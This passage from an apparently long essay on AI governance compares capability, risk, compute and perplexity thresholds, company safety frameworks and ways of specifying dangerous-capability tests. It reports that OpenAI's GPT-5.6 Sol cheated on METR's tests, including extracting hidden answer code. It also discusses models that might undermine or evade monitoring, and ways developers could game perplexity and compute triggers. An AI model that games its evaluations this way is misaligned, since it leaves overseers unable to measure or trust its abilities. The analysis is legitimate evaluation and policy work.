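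Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and some of them concern models that might deceive their developers. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the first level when its instrumental reasoning (its ability to work out intermediate steps towards a goal) gives it "the potential to undermine human control" without safeguards. It reaches the second when it can do this in ways that "cannot be monitored". Almost any capable system has some potential to undermine control, so the first phrase excludes little. The second depends on the monitor as much as on the model. If Google built a better monitor, a model could drop back below the second level without changing. That may be intentional, since a model that people can monitor is safer, but it means the threshold applies to the model and its safeguards together more than to the model's capability. Google describes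 these levels as exploratory and attaches no criterion of acceptable risk to them.

### Stating the risk instead

A risk threshold avoids most of these adverbs because it sets a maximum probability for a given harm. In the general form given by Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They describe a direct and an indirect way to use such a limit. In the direct method, which most industries that have a limit use, a company estimates the risk of an activity and adds safety measures until the estimate falls below the limit. In the indirect method, US nuclear regulators start from the limit and work out in advance which safety measures would keep a plant below it.

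Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect method for AI. A developer or regulator would first set the acceptable risk, then model the steps from an AI ability to the harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how this could give "significantly" a meaning. Suppose society will accept an added probability of 1 in 10,000 per year that someone carries out a particular kind of attack with a model's help. Without the model, each serious attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The permitted amount of help then depends on how many people try:

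| Serious attempts per year | Permitted rise in the chance of success, per attempt | Permitted chance as a multiple of the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 in a million | 6 |
| 200 | 0.5 in a million | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 in a million | 1.05 |

With 20 attempts a year, a model could make each attacker five times as likely to succeed and still stay within the limit. With 2,000 attempts, making each attacker 6% more likely to succeed would exceed it. Nobody knows the number of attempts or the chance of success to within a factor of ten. The calculation still has some use, because it shows that two experts who disagree about what counts as "significant" help may really disagree about how many people are trying, which intelligence agencies might be able to narrow down.

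Aviation and nuclear power have far better inputs. An aircraft maker cannot fly a new design for billions of hours to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion limit, so engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. If three independent control channels each fail once in a thousand hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual principle is that an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

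AI developers have no comparable table of failure rates, and a long run without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. After n trials with no failure, developers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred model-years without a disaster would be consistent with an annual risk of nearly 3%, and showing that the risk was below one in a million would take about three million model-years. This calculation also holds only if the next model resembles the previous ones, which is in doubt. Nor can developers reliably estimate the overall risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Those failures are not independent, because an attacker who finds a way past one filter will often try the same trick on the others.

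Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want companies to write risk thresholds down. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to see the results and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so the company isn't locked into measures that engineers may soon improve on. And it exposes value judgements that a capability threshold tends to hide, such as how to weigh benefits against harms and how much cost a safeguard can justify. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to make those judgements.

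### How twelve frameworks handle numbers

Stelling and colleagues looked for both kinds of threshold when they scored the twelve company frameworks. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. A company that copied the best existing provision on each of the 65 weighted criteria would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%.

No company stated an acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity. xAI gave only a severity, of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. OpenAI stood out with a threshold for AI that improves itself, which a model reaches if it delivers a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. What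 counts as "generational" is still a matter of judgment, but an outsider with the release dates could at least dispute whether progress was five times faster.

Copying existing provisions would not help much here, because the best ones on risk analysis add up to only 39%, against 75% for governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. This is probably partly because nobody yet knows how to write good numerical thresholds and partly because companies don't want to be held to them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded the draft's limits. The final framework does set quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). *Common Elements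 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names xAI and Magic as the two companies that rely most on numerical benchmarks.

In a footnote to its first framework, Meta argued that evaluations are not yet good enough to settle on "a fixed set of quantitative metrics" that show whether a model has the relevant abilities. Experts would deliberate over the evidence instead. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% on this criterion. They accepted that perhaps no fixed set would always be sufficient, but replied that Meta should still publish the tests and thresholds it was using, which could be conservative estimates until better ones were available.

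The two positions are compatible. Meta argues that no list of tests will stay adequate, and the reply is only a request for the current list. A company may have good reasons to withhold some of it, since a detailed biological test can also serve as instructions and a published task is easy to train on. It could still publish the format and the cut-off. In its second framework, Meta again says that it has no fixed set of evaluations, but it promises a report on each closed or open release, with the test results and a comparison with human experts where one is available. This is an improvement, although the report comes out in connection with the launch, when outsiders can no longer do much about a badly chosen test.

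The scores call for some caution, partly because a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high to catch anything. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%, because they counted only explicit commitments in the framework. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, so the 34% does not cover the rewritten version of February 2026.

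### Where experts agree and disagree

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* gives some idea of how specialists would fill the gaps. Its researchers invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, about 70% of them from a network that advises the OECD. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

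Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and preferred panels drawn from several groups (1.08).

Respondents were much less sure about numbers. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, averaged 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for verification, since a number is usually the easiest thing for an outsider to verify. Perhaps respondents thought auditors could check a well-worded description, or perhaps they expected numbers to be gamed, which would fit the mean of 1.20 for Goodhart's law. The average was exactly zero on whether a breached risk threshold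 should automatically block deployment.

Private-sector respondents were neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). They were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, so these differences are based on a small group.

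The survey also had wording problems. Experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof", which could mean that a threshold survives technical change or that somebody updates it often. The researchers meant the second, but acknowledge that respondents may have understood the first. They also note that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have nudged respondents towards supporting them.

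### Levels between safe and dangerous

With a single threshold, a great deal depends on a narrow judgement about which side a model falls on. Most experts in the survey wanted several tiers of capability threshold (0.90), and many companies have them. Future of Life Institute summarises one three-tier scheme, which matches Meta's first framework, as "release", "do not release" and "stop development". In its second framework, Meta labels the upper two tiers "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". Meta now places a model in the High tier if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It considers models below that tier safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against these catastrophes, so a lot still depends on how people interpret "substantially".

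Thresholds that describe a complete attack also make it too easy to conclude that a model has not crossed them. Evaluators need evidence about every step of the attack to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, so they can conclude that it has not if the evidence for even one step is missing or doubtful. For biological weapons the evidence will always have gaps, because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

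This bias can be strong. Suppose an attack has five steps, a model can help with all five, and each step's test detects this 80% of the time, independently of the others. If evaluators require a positive result at every step, they will find that the model has crossed the threshold only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If they require at least three positive results for a warning, they will issue one 94% of the time, but they will also raise more false alarms. A model that can help with only two steps would trigger a warning about 18% of the time if each of the other three tests has a 10% false positive rate.

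The governance researcher Matteo Pistillo argues for tracking what he calls precursory capabilities, the lesser abilities that lead up to a dangerous one. For an automated cyberattack, these might be finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, moving through the network and avoiding detection. A developer would report each ability as it appeared, well before a model could combine them all.

For biological risk, a developer could apply the same idea by keeping its existing thresholds as outer limits and adding intermediate warning levels for particular bottlenecks, with triggers it can measure. In an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, it could record how long a laboratory step takes and how often an expert has to correct the participants. It would fix both the trigger and the response before seeing any results. For instance, if novices with the model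 finished a harmless stand-in for one difficult step in half the usual time, the developer would have to restrict access to that topic and commission a larger trial. Companies already take precautions below their thresholds at their own discretion. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Mythos 5 in June 2026 although it had concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. With a warning level, the company would have to act, and outsiders would know in advance what would require it to.

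Whether extra levels reduce motivated reasoning depends mostly on what happens at each one. If a single threshold blocks the launch, a company has a lot to gain from arguing that its model falls just short. If a warning level requires only a larger trial or tighter access to one topic, the company gains much less by winning that argument, and a safety team has a better chance of prevailing. However, four levels give a company four occasions to argue, and if each definition relies on words like "material" or "substantially", the company will have more vague terms to interpret. Managers can also use a low level as an excuse. They may find it reassuring that a model is "only at the first warning", when the warning was meant to make them look harder.

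Numbers seem best suited to the lowest levels, where a false alarm does little harm. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" as scores on simple benchmarks. It deliberately sets them low because it treats such benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. Lighter measures apply while a developer's best model stays below all the thresholds and has no special training on biological data. Stricter measures take effect once a model exceeds any threshold. A company has little reason to fight over such a trigger unless the stricter measures are very expensive.

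A series of warning levels also has to leave time to respond between one level and the next. If a new model is much stronger than the last, the developer may discover that it has passed several levels at once. Testing during training would help, because the developer could see the first warning in time to prepare for the second. The experts in the survey supported testing during training only moderately (0.83), well below testing before deployment (1.46).

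## Single-number triggers: training compute and perplexity

The benchmark scores that METR suggests as early triggers require someone to write and run a test. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, which they can set a limit on without any test of the model. They count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. OpenAI now proposes a second trigger, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both are more exact than thresholds that use words like "significantly", but neither measures danger directly.

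### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) on every token, a word or piece of a word. For such a model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each parameter, processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

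Meta's Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, fall on either side of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under two thirds of the threshold.

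An auditor can check the result using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If 16,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, they need about 69 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size produces invoices and electricity bills, so a developer would struggle to hide it from anyone with access to the accounts.

Applying the formula takes more care when a model uses only some of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

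### What each line triggers

| Line | Where | Effect of crossing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, but may contest the label |
| 10²⁶ | California's Senate Bill 53 | The company counts as a "frontier developer", with heavier duties if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million |
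| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California |
| 10²⁵ | A draft US federal bill, as the investor David Sacks describes it | The model counts as a frontier model |

These compute thresholds determine which developers must do the testing and reporting that might lead to a release decision. None of the thresholds itself stops a release.

The dispute over the federal draft is about where to set the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had drafted the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim on 30 November that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed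 threshold of 10²⁵. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* also quotes him as arguing that a startup adapting somebody else's freely downloadable 10²⁵-FLOP model "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

A drafter can settle the point behind that "presumably" in one sentence. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's revenue condition exempts most startups from the heavier duties. His complaint about the number itself is harder to answer, because a threshold that covered a handful of companies in 2023 covers many more once the leaders are using 100 times that much compute.

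### The case for a first filter

A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of data before training begins, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. It can then book evaluators and tighten security against theft before the model exists. The number of users and the observed harm are known only after deployment, when a warning is much less useful.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor had questioned such thresholds in 2024, defends a two-stage system. Regulators would require tests for dangerous abilities on every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and would restrict a model only on the basis of its results. Without the threshold, measuring danger directly, as critics prefer, would mean testing every model. If 1,000 new models appeared in a year and a full set of danger tests cost $500,000, testing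 all of them would cost $500 million, while testing the 20 largest would cost $10 million. The companies paying for those 20 tests would already have spent far more on training.

The argument is about dangers that no model yet poses. If new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, a regulator that watches those models will usually see a new danger before it spreads. Transformer suggested setting the compute threshold above GPT-4's level and below the level people expected for GPT-5, then raising it if tests found nothing alarming.

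Later evidence weakens that example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have applied only to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

### How ability grows while the number stands still

Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds more steadily than any other factor. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would still catch the first model with the ability but miss most of the later ones.

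This trend gives regulators reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. Smaller and smaller training runs can produce dangerous abilities, so a regulator worried about their spread should keep lowering it. But ordinary companies can also afford runs that once only the leaders could, so a regulator worried about the burden on small firms should keep raising it. Transformer doesn't say which to choose, and claims only that compute is good at catching a danger the first time it emerges.

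Distillation moves ability below the compute threshold more abruptly. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a large "teacher" model. Suppose the student has 10 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU AI Act also counts computation spent on generating training data. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters per token, at two operations each, writing the text takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is still less than a tenth of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁷. The student doesn't learn everything its teacher can do, but it can be much more capable than its own compute would suggest.

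Post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, can improve it substantially with little extra compute. In a 2023 survey, Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that most post-training techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually at under 1% of the original training cost. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but a technique that adds 1% to the compute barely changes the total.

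The total excludes compute used at run time. If a model finds a working exploit in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check whether each attempt worked, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. Reasoning models similarly benefit from run-time compute when they work through a problem at length before answering. A legislator could try to add run-time compute to the formula, but the user decides how much to use, often long after release.

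In June 2026 Joshua Achiam called FLOP thresholds bad policy and Yo Shavit defended them. Both had worked at OpenAI, so the disagreement is not simply between AI companies and their critics. Whether the thresholds are good policy depends largely on what they are used for. Training compute was always a poor estimate of how dangerous a model is, and it is getting worse. To be useful for choosing which twenty models to test first, it only has to be better than other easily measured indicators, such as revenue or the number of users, and it probably still is. The case for it is much weaker if legislators leave the threshold fixed for five years or treat every model below it as safe.

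### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

No developer is publicly known to have kept a training run below a legal compute threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the compute set as the European threshold, but DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and good reasons to save money regardless of European law.

Even if companies often kept their training compute just below the threshold on purpose, outsiders would struggle to detect it. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for unusually many people reporting incomes just below a tax threshold, and they have millions of returns to search. Only a few dozen models are near 10²⁵ FLOP, and outsiders' estimates for many of them could be wrong by a factor of two. Without internal evidence such as a leaked email, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company trained to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP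 on purpose or by accident.

Developers certainly could stay just under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP when trained on 17 trillion tokens and 9.9 × 10²⁴ when trained on 16.5 trillion, and nobody would notice the missing 3% of the data in the finished product. This is about as easy as the 89% lease was for finance chiefs, so a company near the threshold with something to lose may well try it. A company training at 10²⁷ FLOP would have to give up 99% of its compute. Deliberate avoidance is therefore most likely among mid-sized developers, whose models are less often the first to show a new danger.

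### Defining the frontier by its leaders

A law could keep its threshold from going out of date by tying it to the best models of the past year. For example, it could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run of the last twelve months. If Sacks is right about 10²⁷, the threshold would now be 10²⁶ and would rise without new legislation. The law could instead use test scores, which would also catch an efficient model that did well with little compute. Versions of California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 similarly covered models whose abilities matched those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it.

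A relative threshold is weak because a model does not become less dangerous when the leading models improve. Suppose the law covers every model scoring within 10 points of the year's best, and the best score is 150. A new model at 145 has to undergo testing. A year later the best score is 165, and a new model at 152 is exempt, although it is more capable than the one that had to be tested the year before. If a score of 145 was enough to help someone attack a power grid, it still is, unless defences have improved at the same rate. This is the moving-baseline problem again, since the industry's progress raises the score a model can reach without being tested.

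A relative line also takes away some of compute's main advantage, because a developer planning a run cannot be sure whether the law will cover its model. That depends on what rivals finish in the meantime and on whether anyone knows about the models they keep in-house. A drafter could reduce these problems by fixing the reference model once a year, and by keeping an ability in scope once testers have judged it dangerous, however ordinary it becomes.

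### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, contains two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

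Perplexity is the measure for those thresholds. OpenAI says that perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", is "currently" the most promising basis for shared standards, and that it is the company's closest approximation of model IQ. It wants the conditions for going beyond the first threshold to focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing. It doesn't specify a perplexity value or a test of monitorability, and accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

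The data had come out eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants developers to commit to a first limit and stay within it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

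A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, whose natural logarithm is −4.61. The average negative logarithm per token is therefore 1.15, and its exponential, 3.16, is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

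OpenAI reports the average before the exponential, called log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, its figures convert as follows:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
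| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, not yet known |

Perplexity fixes the worst fault of compute as a trigger. If a better algorithm halves the FLOPs needed to train a model, the model's perplexity stays the same. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, made this point in a reply quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adding that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also monitor perplexity during training, stop at a limit, and forecast it to some extent. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report described predicting the model's final loss on an internal codebase from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

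The number's meaning for safety is much less clear. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess, based on a handful of earlier models from one company, that something important happens around that value.

### How a developer could push perplexity

If the limit were 0.70, a developer that wanted to continue would prefer to report 0.71, much as it would prefer a low score on a hacking test.

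A developer could make a model look weaker by choosing a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, that produces longer tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total negative log-probability of 200. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other cuts it into 200 longer tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this difference and gives about 0.29 bits per byte for both models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he reported 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. As thezvi quotes him, that figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and has access to OpenAI's test data.

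That test data comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Code is more predictable than most prose, so the same model would score differently on novels or biology papers. A developer could stay within a limit on this score by training less on the kind of text in the test and more on everything else. A model built for biology might predict code badly and still be dangerous. Other companies cannot use OpenAI's private code, and any public test text would soon end up in training data.

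Such contamination would make a model look more capable than it is, because a model that has already seen the test text predicts it too well. The model would then reach the limit early, so the developer has a reason to prevent leaks, whereas it would gain from them on an ordinary benchmark. The developer could go too far and remove anything that resembles the test from the training data.

Fine-tuning a model into an assistant tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary text, because the fine-tuning pushes it towards one style of answer. The finished product could have a higher perplexity than the base model while being far more useful to an attacker. An inspector should therefore measure the base model, but the developer partly decides when base training ends. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary between training phases can blur, so a company could hold back its most valuable data for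 a later stage that nobody measures.

A developer could also easily tamper with the score. Scaling down every probability the model assigns by 5% and spreading the remainder over nonsense tokens would raise log-perplexity by about 0.05, from 0.76 to 0.81. Anyone with the weights could undo this with a line of code. The reported score would look ordinary, so an independent reviewer would need access to the model itself to catch the change.

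The largest gap in a perplexity trigger needs no manipulation, because reasoning at run time greatly increases what a model can do but, as OpenAI says, does not lower perplexity. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them and the later model is far more capable. Under a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without triggering anything. He also mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4. If the newer tokeniser cut the test code into fewer tokens, later models would look slightly worse than they were, but that could hardly account for three years of progress.

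The remaining problem is that log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable for any model. If the floor for this test were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. The same drop would therefore mean a larger gain in ability at lower values, so evenly spaced limits would become looser as models improved.

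Replies have been more favourable to the disclosure than to the metric. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and build limits around. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Although thezvi doubts this, he does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. That is true, but it matters less for safety limits, since a model can be wrong fairly often and still be dangerous.

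### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published his own outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day that OpenAI published its text. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. To pace the frontier, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. He proposes no numerical values for them. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. His preference is compatible with the bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic, since a law can use compute to decide whom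 it covers and another measure to decide what they may do.

The speed limit would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work, and the agency could extend the wait. The number of days is easy to check, but somebody has to decide whether a model is "much more capable", when its training finished, and which research counts as safety. For example, a better method of reading a model's internal workings might serve both safety and capability, and a company would be tempted to classify it as safety work.

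Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work is exempt, and that outsiders cannot audit its six-week delay to the next model either, because only Anthropic knows the original date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to specify one that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

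Perplexity may be most useful for triggering the waiting period. To decide whether a new model is much more capable than the last, an agency could compare two base models from the same company, using the same tokeniser and the same private text. This would avoid most of the problems of comparing rival companies' models, and a fall of, say, 0.03 could start the waiting period automatically. The agency would still need another trigger for models that improved mainly through post-training, as OpenAI's did for most of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

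## Specifying the test and the cut-off

Version (c) of the cyber criterion blocks a general release if the model solves 25 or more of 50 unpublished hacking tasks within a stated budget. The tester would still have to decide which software tools the model gets, how many tries it has at each task, and what to do if it finds the answer key instead of hacking the target. A developer that makes these decisions after seeing some results can often choose whether the release is blocked.

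### Nine choices to settle in advance

The table lists what a test specification has to fix, with one invented way of completing version (c).

| Choice | A version (c) that settles it |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | 50, drawn by lot from a pool that an outside body wrote |
| Tools and scaffold (the software around the model) | The best result from three named set-ups, including the one customers will use |
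| Compute budget | $500 per task |
| Attempts | Three per task, with one success enough |
| Elicitation effort | Four weeks' work by a named team, on a copy of the model that does not refuse |
| Human baseline | Professionals' results on the same tasks, including those who gave up |
| Cheating | Close the loophole and run the task again |
| Scoring | By outcome, such as retrieving a planted file, whatever the method |
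| Combining tests | Reaching the cut-off on this test or on either of two others stops the release |

Even the number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a model reaches the cut-off. If a model solves each task on a quarter of its attempts, then with one attempt per task it would solve 12 or 13 out of 50 on average, well short of the cut-off. With three attempts, its chance of solving each task is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and it would solve about 29 on average.

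Published scores often differ in the number of attempts they allow, which makes them hard to use as cut-offs. METR's template for developers behind the frontier leaves the cut-offs blank and prints reference scores beside them. For one biology test, the reference score for OpenAI's o1-preview is 73.1%, based on the model's most common answer across 32 attempts. For another test in the same row, the reference score for o1 is 33% on a single attempt. A developer filling in the blanks would need to copy the number of attempts along with the score.

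The template sets a stricter standard for elicitation. To conclude that a model can't do a task, testers must try as hard as a malicious person with the full model and its code would, which could include training the model on harmful tasks or running several copies together. This standard doesn't quantify the effort, so a specification should also state the staff time for elicitation.

METR's rule for combining tests requires a model to stay below every cut-off. This suits tests that each cover a separate route to harm, because a model that is excellent at finding software flaws and poor at everything else could still have a low average score. The rule also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of exceeding the cut-off on each of six independent tests, it has a 47% chance of exceeding at least one.

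### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

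| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a criterion blocked the release of any model that reached 40 hours, about one working week, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under either alternative. Under the usual rule, Sol also looks unremarkable, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

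METR had set its rule before the test, so someone applying it literally could have taken 11.3 hours as the result. METR did not rely on any of the three numbers. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems sensible, but it rests partly on figures from the company whose model was being tested. A specification could require testers to report the result under each treatment of cheating and treat the test as unresolved if the results fall on both sides of the cut-off.

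None of the three ways of handling cheating is obviously right for a danger test. A model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with skills it never showed, though this is more reasonable in a hacking test, because breaking into the scoring system is a kind of hacking. Excluding cheats can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks, as it did with Sol.

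Rerunning a task with the loophole closed gives better information than marking the answer wrong, when testers have the resources to do it. Anthropic used both methods to correct Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In one configuration, it found three further answers that the model had reached by unintended means and marked them wrong, which lowered the score by 0.24 percentage points. In another, it found eleven such answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so this score also fell by 0.24 points. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points.

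A specification also has to define which number in an estimate's range is compared with the limit. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Under a 240-minute limit, the model would pass if the central estimate were used and fail if the upper end were used.

### One model, two harnesses

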